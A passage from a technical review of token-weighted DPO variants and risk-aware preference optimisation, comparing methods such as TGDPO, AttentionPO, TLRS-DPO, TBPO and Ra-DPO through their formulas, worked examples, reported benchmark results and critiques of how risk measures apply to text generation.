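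The paper reports gains over the best baseline of up to 7.5 points on MT-Bench, 6.2 on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.3 on Arena-Hard. The MT-Bench gain is in the percentage of comparisons won against GPT-4, which rose from 29.4 with DPO to 36.9 with TGDPO on the 3B model. On the 1-to-10 scale that MT-Bench usually uses, the same model improved from 7.9 to 8.1. Nearly all the win rates are multiples of 1/160, consistent with 80 questions of two turns each, so 7.5 points is a difference of 12 judgements. With the 8B model and the ArmoRM reward model, TGDPO was slightly worse than DPO on MT-Bench by both measures (45.0 against 46.3 per cent, and 7.9 against 8.2).

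The gains on the other two benchmarks are more consistent. TGDPO beat DPO in all four main settings, by 1.7 to 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 2.2 to 4.3 points on Arena-Hard.

When Zhu and colleagues trained until the loss converged, DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 41.7 to 30.7 per cent, while TGDPO reached 43.9 per cent. If this result holds up, TGDPO users would need less trial and error to decide when to stop training.

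The paper also describes the method as robust to the quality of the token reward, because DPO models trained with betas of 0.1 and 0.01 led to nearly equal results. But the source of the reward made a large difference in another experiment, which started from a model with supervised fine-tuning only. TGDPO won 12.8 per cent of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons with a token reward from DPO and 26.9 per cent with one from SimPO, a preference method that needs no reference model. SimPO alone won 16.4 per cent.

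### Attention as a measure of importance

Training an extra model just to find the weights is expensive. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, obtain them from the reference model itself. They show it both responses and ask which is better, and it answers with a single token, "A" or "B". In producing that token, the model assigns an attention weight to every earlier token, which controls how much information it draws from there. The method, AttentionPO, reads these weights from the last layer and averages them over the layer's attention heads and over both orders of presentation. It then rescales them to add up to 1 within each response:

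$$\omega_t=|y|\,a_t,\qquad \sum_t a_t=1$$

Multiplying by the response length $|y|$ keeps the average weight at 1, as in DPO. Models often give the first token a lot of attention regardless of what it is, so in responses of at least five tokens the method resets that token's weight to the average. The method requires two extra forward passes per pair.

The resulting weights are very uneven. On average, the heaviest token in a response has about 12 per cent of the total weight in one model and 9 per cent in the other, roughly 33 times an equal share in both. Tokens such as "True", "No", "Yes" and "doesn" have the highest average weights. This looks reasonable for a judge, but the high averages may come partly from answers of one or two words, where each token automatically has a large share.

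These weights, unlike those in TIS-DPO and TGDPO, don't depend on which response won, so the two preference probabilities add up to 1. But they do depend on the other response in the pair, so the same answer can have different implicit rewards in different pairs, which the Bradley-Terry model doesn't allow. Huang and colleagues derive the loss from an RL objective with token-weighted rewards and penalties. They call the resulting policy "near-optimal" because the weighted probabilities no longer form an ordinary distribution.

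Attention also doesn't distinguish good tokens from bad ones, since a judge model may attend to a word because it is right or because it is wrong. If it attended to "not" because it is a poor opening for "not bad", that token's weight would rise, and training would reinforce the mistake more strongly than DPO does. TIS-DPO and TGDPO at least reduce the weight of such a token if their reward estimate is correct.

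The experiments trained two versions of Llama 3 8B, the Instruct model and one with only supervised fine-tuning, on about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs each. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. With the Instruct model, AttentionPO won 58.3 per cent of AlpacaEval comparisons, against 44.7 for DPO and 37.3 for TDPO. It scored 7.19 on MT-Bench, against 6.73 for DPO and 6.64 for TDPO, but was slightly behind DPO on Arena-Hard (52.1 against 54.0 per cent). With the supervised fine-tuned model, AttentionPO beat DPO on Arena-Hard (49.7 against 38.5 per cent) and was about level with it on MT-Bench.

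In another experiment, Huang and colleagues prompted the reference model to divide each response into parts and rate their importance from 1 to 5. The model often failed to reproduce the text accurately, which left only about 10,000 usable pairs. Training on those for five epochs still gave 61.4 per cent on Arena-Hard, nine points more than weighting by attention, with almost the same AlpacaEval win rate. The data and the number of epochs differed, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that a model's explicit ratings may work about as well as its attention.

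### What "risk" means in TLRS-DPO

Ji and Wan (2026), in *TLRS-DPO*, leave the weights inside the DPO loss at 1 and add a penalty for certain tokens of the rejected response. They call a token's score its risk:

$$r_t=g\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l^t\mid s_t^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l^t\mid s_t^l)}\Big)$$

Here $g$ is a function that never returns a negative number, such as ReLU, which replaces negative inputs with zero. The score therefore measures how much more probable a token of the rejected response is under the current policy than under the reference model. It uses no information about harm or what might follow the token.

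The method next sets a threshold for each response, equal to the median score plus $\kappa$ times the median distance from that median. The tokens at or above the threshold form the set $\Omega$, and their average score enters the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TLRS}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\lambda\,\frac{\alpha_k}{|\Omega|}\sum_{t\in\Omega}r_t$$

The factor $\alpha_k$ grows during training, so the penalty starts small. The formula increases the pressure on risky tokens, although the paper sometimes describes the method as "down-weighting" them. Like the token-level term in CHiP, the penalty is outside the logistic function, so it doesn't fade as that function saturates.

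The penalty in TLRS-DPO averages the highest scores among the positions of one fixed text. In finance and risk-aware training, a risk measure turns a distribution of possible outcomes into one number. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), for example, averages the worst outcomes. The penalty has a similar form, but it is not a risk measure in this sense because no outcome is uncertain. The method would also assign the same risk to a harmless word and a dangerous one if their log-ratios were equal.

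The score can mark a good token as risky. Suppose the policy has learned from other comparisons that "very" is a good opening, and its log-ratio has risen to 0.4, while that of "bad" after "very" has fallen to −3. With ReLU, the risks in the rejected response "very bad" are 0.4 and 0. With $\kappa=1$ the threshold is 0.4, so the method singles out "very" rather than "bad". TGDPO would treat a positive log-ratio in a rejected response as evidence that the token was good, and lower its probability less. If a log-ratio is an advantage, as in the Q-function reading, TGDPO has the better interpretation. Ji and Wan's method needs a high log-ratio to be a sign of overconfidence, which is plausible early in training or where the data are noisy, but not in general.

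The threshold often has no effect if $g$ is ReLU. DPO tends to push more than half of a rejected response's token log-ratios to zero or below. When this happens, the median and the median distance are both zero, so every token passes the threshold for any $\kappa$, although only tokens with positive log-ratios add to the penalty.

Ji and Wan experimented mainly with Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct, using training data that included UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and mathematics problems. They report that TLRS-DPO won 73.4 per cent of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons, against 62.8 for DPO and 70.2 for TIS-DPO. The share of safe responses was 86.8 per cent for TLRS-DPO, 76.2 for DPO and 82.9 for TIS-DPO. When they flipped 20 per cent of the training labels, the AlpacaEval win rate fell by 2.9 percentage points for TLRS-DPO and 8.7 for DPO. They did not include TDPO as a baseline.

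Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. The main results table doesn't show which of the models produced its figures. The paper also reports that average token risk fell by about 40 per cent, but training penalises this quantity directly, so the fall is weak evidence of safety. In the ablation, the version without token-level scoring reached 75.1 per cent on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 72.4 per cent for plain DPO. Without the scores, however, the printed loss is the same as the DPO loss, so the gain must come from something missing from the formula.

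### A preference model at every step

The methods so far start from a preference between whole responses and then distribute it among the tokens. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, reverse the order. Their method, token-level Bregman preference optimisation (TBPO), assumes a separate Bradley-Terry model at each step $t$:

$$P(y_w^t\succ y_l^t\mid s_t^w,s_t^l)=\sigma\big(S(s_t^w,y_w^t)-S(s_t^l,y_l^t)\big)$$

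The score $S$ is the reference model's value of the token, $Q_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$, in TBPO-Q and its advantage, $A_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$, in TBPO-A. Both use TDPO's token-level objective and aim at the same target policy, $\pi^\dagger$.

Substituting TDPO's formulas for $Q$ and $A$ gives a margin for each step:

$$m_t=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w^t\mid s_t^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w^t\mid s_t^w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l^t\mid s_t^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l^t\mid s_t^l)}+\beta\big(b(s_t^w)-b(s_t^l)\big)$$

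The last term corrects for the two tokens following different texts. In TBPO-A, $b$ is the forward KL at that position, which the program estimates. In TBPO-Q, it is $\log Z$, which a small additional network learns to predict.

To fit the model, Nguyen and colleagues use density-ratio matching, which adjusts a ratio of model probabilities until it matches a ratio in the data. Here the ratio in the data is the odds that the losing token is the better one, and the model's version is $R_t=e^{-m_t}$. A Bregman divergence measures the mismatch. It is the gap between a convex function $h$ and its tangent, and different choices of $h$ give different losses. The unknown odds drop out of the derivation, leaving

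$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TBPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(h'(R_t)R_t-h(R_t)-h'\big(R_t^{-1}\big)\Big)\Big]$$

where $T$ is the length of the shorter response. Any further tokens of the longer response don't contribute. The experiments use a power function for $h$ with two adjustable constants. With $h(R)=R\log R-(1+R)\log(1+R)$, the expression in the sum simplifies to $-2\log\sigma(m_t)$, which makes the comparison with TDPO simple. TDPO1 adds up the advantages and applies the logistic function once, to the total. TBPO-A applies it at every step and then averages.

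This matters when a preferred response contains a bad token. The film example compared "not bad" with "very bad". If its policy is the reference model, the opening "not" has a $Q$ of 2 and "very" a $Q$ of 3, so the step-level model gives "not" a 27 per cent chance of winning. At the second step, TBPO-Q compares rewards of 3 and 0, which gives "not bad" a 95 per cent chance. Nguyen and colleagues define the probability of preferring the whole response as the product of these two probabilities, which is 26 per cent, whereas the ordinary Bradley-Terry model gives 95 per cent. The product for the opposite preference is 3 per cent, so the two products add up to only 29 per cent. The definition leaves out the remaining 71 per cent, which is the probability that each response wins one step.

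The derivation in effect assumes that the preferred response has the preferred token at every step, so the loss treats the label as a preference for "not" over "very". Nguyen and colleagues reply to such objections that TBPO does not simply copy the label to every token, because the correction term accounts for differences between the preceding texts. But at the first step both responses follow the same prompt, so the correction is zero.

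DPO also pushes "not" upwards, but its push weakens sooner. Suppose the policy already has the right advantages, with a margin of −1 at the first step and +4 at the second. DPO uses only the total margin of 3, so the weight on both tokens falls to 0.05. With the logistic $h$, TBPO-A gives the first step a weight of 0.73 and the second a weight of 0.02, so most of the remaining push goes towards reversing the first step's margin, which was already correct.

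Other pairs can outweigh this error. If labellers compare many responses sampled from the reference model, those that open with "not" beat those that open with "very" 33 per cent of the time, so TBPO would still learn that "very" is the better opening. However, the step-level model predicts 27 per cent from the true values, so Bradley-Terry models of whole responses and of single steps can't both be exactly right here. Real prompts usually come with only one or a few pairs, so the correction has to come from generalisation across prompts.

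The experiments compare TBPO with several methods on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, trained on UltraFeedback pairs. On six tests of general ability, including mathematics and factual knowledge, TBPO-Q averaged 60.95 with Mistral and 70.38 with Llama. BPO, the most informative baseline, applies the same kind of ratio matching to whole responses and scored 58.29 and 65.72. The gap suggests that matching ratios at every step helps. However, these tests mostly have a correct answer, so they reveal little about preferences. On 200 prompts from the Anthropic data, two judge models compared each Llama model's replies with the preferred responses in the data set. TBPO had the highest win rates after a correction for length, and its replies were the shortest. On MT-Bench, many comparisons with TDPO were ties, and TBPO won most of the rest.

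### How TDPO performs in other authors' experiments

Four of these papers include TDPO as a baseline, so their results help check its eight-point lead over DPO in the original dialogue experiment. The last column shows the result for each paper's own method. For TIS-DPO, this is the version that uses DPO-trained models, and for TBPO it is the Q variant. All figures are percentages except the averages in the last two rows.

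| Source | Model | Measure | DPO | TDPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | LLaMA 2 7B | Safe replies (PKU data) | 74.4 | 75.9 | 96.7 |
| Liu and colleagues | Mistral 7B | Safe replies (PKU data) | 81.2 | 82.3 | 98.7 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct, PairRM data | AlpacaEval 2 wins | 41.7 | 40.7 | 43.9 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct, ArmoRM data | AlpacaEval 2 wins | 40.8 | 41.3 | 42.5 |
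| Zhu and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 wins | 29.6 | 30.3 | 35.8 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | AlpacaEval 2 wins | 40.8 | 41.5 | 43.0 |
| Huang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned only | AlpacaEval wins | 17.7 | 6.2 | 20.2 |
| Huang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct, PairRM data | AlpacaEval wins | 44.7 | 37.3 | 58.3 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Mistral 7B | Average of six ability tests | 59.3 | 58.4 | 61.0 |
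| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Average of six ability tests | 66.2 | 67.9 | 70.4 |

Averaging these rows would be meaningless because a safety rate, a win rate against GPT-4 and an average over mathematics and knowledge tests measure different things. The training data, starting models and judges also differ. The tables label the baseline only as "TDPO", which could refer to either of the method's two losses.

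TDPO's results differ even between papers with nearly the same set-up. Zhu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on its own responses to UltraFeedback prompts, ranked by the PairRM reward model, and both report AlpacaEval win rates against GPT-4 Turbo. TDPO trails DPO by one point in the first paper and by more than seven in the second. The most likely reason is tuning. Huang and colleagues took the settings for DPO and most other baselines, but not TDPO, from earlier work that had searched for the best values. Their TDPO model barely improved on its starting point, so it seems to have been undertrained, which would make this an unfair test of the loss.

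Outside those two rows, TDPO and DPO are always within two points of each other, and TDPO is ahead in six of eight cases. That fits the suspicion that much of TDPO's original lead came from a weak DPO baseline. However, researchers who propose a new method have little reason to tune an old one carefully, so these figures may understate how well TDPO can perform.

The same caution applies to the newer methods. In its own paper, TIS-DPO with LLaMA 2 raised the share of safe replies by 22 points over DPO. When Ji and Wan used it as a baseline, the gain was under seven points. In ability tests by Nguyen and colleagues, it beat DPO by only about half a point. The models and tests differ here too, but so far the people who proposed each weighting scheme have reported its largest gains.

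## Risk measures and where chance enters text generation

TDPO's sequential KL divergence is a sum of averages, one for each position in a response. The average at a position can be the same whether the policy has moderately changed the probability of a common token or nearly eliminated a rare one. A risk measure can differ between these cases because it can give bad outcomes more weight than the average does. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces Ra-DPO, which replaces TDPO's average with such a measure.

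A risk measure needs something random to act on, and in text generation it is surprisingly easy to apply one where nothing is random.

### Definition and sign convention

Let $C$ be a cost, a random number for which larger is worse. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, require two properties of a risk measure $\rho$. The first is monotonicity: a cost that is at least as high in every case must have at least as high a risk. The second is translation invariance, which means that adding a known amount $c$ to the cost adds exactly $c$ to the risk. Most risk measures in use are also convex, so the risk of a mixture of two costs never exceeds the same mixture of their risks:

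$$\rho(C+c)=\rho(C)+c,\qquad \rho\big(\lambda C+(1-\lambda)C'\big)\le\lambda\rho(C)+(1-\lambda)\rho(C')\quad(0\le\lambda\le1)$$

The usual measures also assign zero risk to a cost of zero. Together with translation invariance, this means that the risk of a known cost $c$ is the cost itself, $\rho(c)=c$.

For a reward $X$, where larger is better, the matching measure is $\Phi(X)=-\rho(-X)$. Like $\rho$, it is translation invariant, but it is concave instead of convex. From here on, $\rho$ applies to costs and $\Phi$ to rewards. Under risk aversion, $\rho$ is at or above the average cost and $\Phi$ is at or below the average reward. Drift is a cost, so its risk measure is $\rho$.

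### CVaR and the entropic risk measure

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst share $q$ of outcomes. For costs and rewards respectively,

$$\rho_q(C)=\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\tfrac1q\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\eta,0)\big]\Big\},\qquad \Phi_q(X)=\frac1q\int_0^q F_X^{-1}(\tau)\,d\tau$$

where $F_X^{-1}(\tau)$ is the value below which a share $\tau$ of the rewards lie. The best $\eta$ in the first formula is the threshold at which the worst share begins. With $q=1$, CVaR is the mean, and as $q$ approaches zero it approaches the worst possible outcome. The literature has no agreed parameter: Zhang and colleagues write $1-\alpha$ where Shapiro and Li write $\alpha$, so 0.9 in one paper means 0.1 in the other.

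The entropic risk measure has no threshold. It takes all outcomes into account but weights them exponentially:

$$\rho_\gamma(C)=\frac1\gamma\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\gamma C}\big],\qquad \Phi_\gamma(X)=-\frac1\gamma\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\gamma X}\big]$$

A larger $\gamma$ means more aversion to risk, and as $\gamma$ approaches zero the measure approaches the mean.

A 10 per cent chance of a cost of 1 has a mean of 0.1, a CVaR of 1 with $q=0.1$, and an entropic risk of 0.16 with $\gamma=1$. If the cost doubles to 2, the mean and CVaR double, but the entropic risk roughly triples to 0.49. A sensible $\gamma$ therefore depends on the scale of the costs, whereas $q$ has the same meaning on any scale.

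### Static and nested risk

Suppose a task has two steps, and each independently incurs a cost of 1 with probability 0.1. The total cost is 0 with probability 0.81, 1 with probability 0.18 and 2 with probability 0.01, so the mean is 0.2.

A static risk measure is computed once, from the total. The worst 10 per cent of cases are the 1 per cent with a total of 2 and another 9 per cent with a total of 1, so static CVaR is $(0.01\times2+0.09\times1)/0.1=1.1$.

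A nested risk measure starts from the last step and works backwards. Before the second step, the worst 10 per cent of outcomes cost 1, so that step has a risk of 1 whatever happened earlier. Before the first step, the number to assess is that step's cost plus 1, which is 2 in the worst 10 per cent of cases:

$$\rho\big(C_1+\rho(C_2\mid \text{step 1})\big)=2$$

Nested CVaR equals the highest possible cost here, although that cost has a probability of only 1 per cent. Over a hundred such steps, the mean is 10, static CVaR is about 15.5 and nested CVaR is 100, which is the cost of an event with probability $10^{-100}$. Few people would choose that figure to describe the risk. A milder measure stays closer to the mean. Averaging the worst 99 per cent of outcomes at each step, instead of the worst 10 per cent, gives a nested CVaR of 10.1 over the hundred steps.

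Nesting gives a recursion in which the risk of an unfinished task depends only on the next step and the risks that could follow it, just as $Q$ and $V$ do for averages. It also gives time consistency. By the test in *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025), this means that new information cannot change an agent's mind about which of two things is riskier.

Static CVaR fails the test of time consistency. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) notes that a decision-maker who uses a static measure can find $Y$ riskier than $Z$ in every possible state tomorrow and still find $Z$ riskier today. In an example that uses CVaR of the worst half of outcomes, good and bad news are equally likely tomorrow.

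| | Cost $Y$ | Cost $Z$ |
|---|---|---|
| After good news | 1 | 0 |
| After bad news | 10 or 2, equally likely | 8 |
| CVaR after good news | 1 | 0 |
| CVaR after bad news | 10 | 8 |
| Static CVaR today | 6 | 8 |
| Nested CVaR today | 10 | 8 |

$Y$ is riskier than $Z$ after either kind of news, but static CVaR computed today ranks $Z$ as riskier. This happens because the worst half of today's cases includes everything that can follow bad news, and $Y$ averages only 6 across those cases. Nested CVaR ranks $Y$ as riskier both today and after the news.

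Nested risk is harder to interpret, however, because it depends on when chance resolves as well as on how likely each total is. In the two-step task, a single draw with probabilities 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01 would have a CVaR of 1.1. Splitting the same distribution into two draws gives a nested CVaR of 2. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, argue that a dynamic measure should be free to distinguish these cases, since getting news early is different from getting it late. That is reasonable for an investor who can act on early news, but it is awkward for text. A tokenizer that splits a word into two tokens adds a step, which can change the nested risk of a response even if the probability of every finished text stays the same.

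The entropic measure avoids the problem. In the two-step task with $\gamma=1$, it gives 0.32 whether applied once or step by step, because the exponential turns a sum of independent costs into a product. Beiglböck and colleagues prove that a time-consistent measure whose initial value depends only on the distribution of the total must be entropic if it gives every possible loss a positive risk. Their proof needs only two periods. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) shows that the parameter must also stay the same at every step.

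The entropic measure lacks proportional scaling, as the doubled cost above showed. According to *RASR* (2022), the mean and the worst case are the only convex risk measures that depend on the distribution alone, are time consistent and scale proportionally.

### Two earlier uses in preference learning

*Risk-averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, by Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2024), added a static risk measure to the reinforcement-learning stage of RLHF. Zhang and colleagues object that such a method considers risk only for whole responses and overlooks how a model generates them. This objection is weaker than it seems, because labellers judge whole responses and a static measure is easy to interpret, for example as the average quality of the worst tenth of responses. A measure applied token by token is harder to interpret, so it would need some other advantage.

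The other use is theoretical. *RA-PbRL* (Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that learns from comparisons between its own attempts at a task. In each episode the agent runs two policies and is told only which attempt a judge preferred. The probability that the judge prefers one attempt to the other depends on the difference in their rewards, as in the Bradley-Terry model. An attempt's reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights.

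Comparisons of this kind do not determine how a reward divides among steps. Zhao and colleagues therefore require a risk measure that gives the same result for every division. Static measures satisfy this automatically, because they use only the total. For nested measures, the paper moves the whole reward to the end and lets the state include the full history:

$$Q(h,a)=\Phi_{s'\sim P}\big(V(h,a,s')\big),\qquad V(h)=Q\big(h,\pi(h)\big),\qquad V(\text{finished attempt})=r$$

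Here $h$ is the history, $a$ is the action and $s'$ is the next state, which the environment draws from $P$. Any reward already earned is a known amount, so by translation invariance one can move it in or out of $\Phi$. This recursion therefore gives the same initial value as one with separate step rewards.

The main theorems bound the regret, meaning the total shortfall from the best policy during learning (unrelated to the regret preference model). For both static and nested objectives, regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode tends to zero. But the nested bound also contains a factor of one over the square root of the smallest probability with which any policy visits a state it can reach. If that probability is 1 in 10,000, the factor is 100. Zhao and colleagues construct cases in which no algorithm can avoid this dependence. An agent with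 a nested objective has to learn about rare states because a single bad one can determine the value of every state before it.

In simulations with four states, three actions and six steps, RA-PbRL had lower regret than two earlier algorithms. The researchers ran 50 trials per setting, at risk levels from 0.05 to 0.40. They also tested the algorithm on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, using linear approximations. None of these tests involved a language model, and the bounds would be of little use for one because they grow with the number of states. For text, that is the number of possible partial responses, and almost every long one is extremely rare.

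Later work has made the degree of caution adjustable. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts an approach from reinforcement learning in which the agent receives a risk preference as an input rather than being trained for one fixed preference.

### What is random when the next state is certain

In RA-PbRL the policy is deterministic and the environment is random. In text generation, chance enters only when the policy samples the next token.

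This matters for Ra-DPO, because Zhang and colleagues adapt their recursion from Zhao and colleagues:

$$Q_\pi(s_t,a_t)=R(s_t,a_t)+\Phi\big(V_\pi(s_{t+1})\big),\qquad V_\pi(s_t)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q_\pi(s_t,a)\big]$$

The state $s_{t+1}$ is certain given $s_t$ and $a_t$, so $V_\pi(s_{t+1})$ is a known number. $\Phi$ leaves a known number unchanged and therefore drops out. The only randomness left is in the draw of the token, and the second equation takes an ordinary average over it. Read literally, these are the standard risk-neutral equations for any choice of risk measure.

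A second version in the same paper writes the token $y^{t+1}$ inside $\Phi$, which may mean that $\Phi$ should act on the draw of that token. But the equation names no distribution for it. To make the recursion sensitive to risk, one could put the measure where the chance is:

$$V_\pi(s_t)=\Phi_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q_\pi(s_t,a)\big],\qquad Q_\pi(s_t,a_t)=R(s_t,a_t)+V_\pi(s_{t+1})$$

This version does change the values. In the earlier film example, "very" leads to a reward of 4 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise, while "not" leads to 3 or 1 with equal probability. The average reward is 3 for "very" and 2 for "not". The entropic measure with $\gamma=1$ reverses the order, with 1.33 for "very" and 1.57 for "not", because it gives more weight to low rewards and "very" has a 0.25 chance of a reward of 0. CVaR of the lowest quarter also ranks "not" higher, with 0 for "very" and 1 for "not".

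It is debatable whether a model should be averse to this kind of risk, since the model's own sampling creates the risk. A policy that always followed "very" with "good" would earn 4 without any risk, and training for average reward already pushes in that direction. The argument for risk aversion is stronger when the values are calculated as if a fixed reference model writes the rest, as in TDPO, because the policy being trained then has no influence on the later tokens.

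The prompt is random too. A model may give a harmful answer to every prompt 10 per cent of the time, or it may always give one to a particular tenth of prompts and never to the others. If a harmful answer has a loss of 1 and any other answer a loss of 0, pooling all the answers gives a CVaR of 1 for the worst tenth in both cases. Averaging each prompt's CVaR instead gives 1 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. A phrase like "the worst tenth of responses" therefore needs to specify whether it means the worst tenth of all responses or the worst tenth for each prompt.

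Finally, judges differ in how they rate the same response. Zhao and colleagues motivate their work partly by pointing to responses that harm only a minority of users, since an average can hide such harm. If one user in ten finds an answer harmful, average harm is 0.1, but CVaR over users is 1. Their formal model doesn't cover this case, because it has a single reward function for everyone and the judge's randomness affects only the feedback. A risk measure over users would need data that separates real disagreement from error, which preference datasets with one judgement per pair cannot provide.

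(In a longer conversation the next state can be uncertain after all, because a user or an external tool adds text that the model did not choose. The original recursion would then have something to act on.)

### Robustness to wrong labels

Risk aversion also differs from robustness to bad data, although two methods called "robust DPO" make the terms easy to confuse. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each label has been flipped at random with a known probability below one half. Their loss subtracts a multiple of the loss for the reversed label, so that its average over the random flips equals the loss on clean labels. This correction gives bad outcomes no special weight. Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, put an interval around each estimated reward, wider where there are few comparisons, and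 optimise for the worst case, which is the lowest reward in the interval. With enough data the intervals shrink and this caution disappears, whereas CVaR still penalises a gamble with perfectly known odds. CVaR also has a worst-case interpretation, through the duality that Shapiro and Li mention, but it concerns the outcomes rather than the labels. The CVaR of the worst tenth is the highest average cost under any distribution that makes no outcome more than ten times as likely as before.

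### Drift at a single position

TDPO's divergence term involves a random draw of the next token from the reference model. The forward KL is the average of $\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta)$ over such draws. The two policies below have the same forward KL at one position.

| | Reference model | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Cost, policy 1 | Cost, policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.837 | −0.108 | −0.179 |
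| Second token | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.063 | 0 | 1.155 |
| Third token | 0.09 | 0.0199 | 0.09 | 1.509 | 0 |
| Fourth token | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 4.605 | 0 |
| **Mean (forward KL)** | | | | **0.106** | **0.106** |
| **Entropic, $\gamma=1$** | | | | **0.80** | **0.28** |
| **Average of the top 10%** | | | | **1.82** | **1.16** |
| **Average of the bottom 10%** | | | | **−0.108** | **−0.179** |

Policy 1 has almost eliminated a rare token, while policy 2 has made a common one about a third as likely. The mean does not distinguish them, but CVaR and especially the entropic measure assign more risk to policy 1.

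The last row shows the result of applying the reward form of CVaR to a cost by mistake. The result depends only on the token that the policy now favours most, and it falls as the policy favours that token even more, so penalising this value would encourage drift.

Zhang and colleagues' paper mixes sign conventions. The main text defines risk measures as concave, which is the form for rewards, while the appendix gives CVaR in the form for costs. The appendix's entropic formula is $\frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}[e^{-\beta G}]$, where $\beta$ has the role of $\gamma$ and $G$ is a return. If $G$ is replaced by $\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta)$ and $\beta$ is 1, the exponential becomes $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. As long as the reference model gives every token some probability, the average of this ratio under the reference model is the sum of the policy's probabilities, which is 1. Its logarithm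 is zero, so this "risk" is zero for every policy, however far it has drifted. The correct form for costs gives the 0.80 in the table.

Even with the right sign, these measures can be very sensitive to rare tokens. Shapiro and Li prove that an extreme outcome with arbitrarily small probability can change CVaR, like the mean, by any amount. If policy 1 cut the fourth token's probability from 0.0001 to $10^{-10}$, the forward KL would rise from 0.106 to 0.24, CVaR from 1.82 to 3.20 and the entropic measure from 0.80 to 13.8. Yet the reference model writes that token only once in a hundred draws, and losing it may not matter to readers.

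The tail also captures only tokens that the policy has made less likely, because a token it has made more likely has a negative cost and never appears among the worst outcomes. In the earlier example with "The film was", policy A had cut the probability of the sensible word "fine" to almost zero, and policy B had raised that of the nonsensical "purple" from 0.02 to 0.30. The average of the highest 10 per cent of costs is 3.89 for policy A and 0.34 for policy B. Drawing tokens from the policy instead and using $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the cost reverses the order, with 0.68 for A and 2.71 for B. A developer who worries about new, unwanted text would need this second measure, while the one based on forward KL guards against losing words that the reference model would have used.

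## Tests of risk-aware training and its extension to safety limits

Ra-DPO keeps the form of TDPO's two losses but replaces the sequential KL divergence with the sequential risk ratio, which applies a risk measure instead of an average at every position. Ra-DPO1 corresponds to TDPO1, and Ra-DPO2 corresponds to TDPO2, including its stopped gradient and coefficient alpha. Zhang and colleagues expect the change to reduce drift without losing accuracy, and most of their experiments measure drift and accuracy.

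### Drift and accuracy on film reviews and dialogue

The first experiment used GPT-2 Large and IMDb film reviews, with the same kind of reference model as in the TDPO experiments. Zhang and colleagues trained Ra-DPO1 with CVaR, setting its risk parameter $\mu$ to 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, and compared it with TDPO. They tracked the sequential KL on the preferred and rejected responses. They also tracked the reward accuracy, which is the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranks correctly. They report that Ra-DPO1 matched or exceeded TDPO's accuracy with less drift from the reference model.

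These results appear only as curves. The drift axis extends to 17.5 for preferred responses and 12 for rejected ones, which suggests that the models drifted further on preferred responses. The TDPO1 gradient would produce this pattern because it favors increasing divergence on preferred responses, and the gradient terms in Ra-DPO1 have the same signs.

The second experiment used the Anthropic dialogue data and two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues trained Ra-DPO2 with the same four CVaR settings and with the entropic measure at 5, 7 and 9. They tried each setting with an alpha of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and kept beta at 0.1. They compared Ra-DPO2 only with TDPO2 in this experiment. DPO, PPO and KTO (a method whose loss is based on a psychological theory of how people judge gains and losses) appear only in a later test of win rates.

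Zhang and colleagues conclude that Ra-DPO2 almost always had higher accuracy and less drift than TDPO2, most clearly when alpha was small. But when they repeated the 1.4B experiment with three random seeds and an alpha of 0.5, they described the accuracy of Ra-DPO2, with CVaR or an entropic setting of 5, as comparable to TDPO2's but more stable, and its drift as consistently low. The better-supported claim is therefore that Ra-DPO2 has comparable accuracy and less drift.

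None of the dialogue models learned much. In the summary plots for the 2.8B model, accuracy is about 54 to 58 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and the 67 per cent that Zeng and colleagues reported for TDPO2 with the same base model and data. The plots also show a sequential KL of about 0.6 to 1.6 per response. Over 200 tokens, a total of 1 is only 0.005 per position. The dialogue results therefore compare penalties on models that barely differ from the reference model, and they may not hold for longer or more aggressive training.

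### A better penalty or a heavier one

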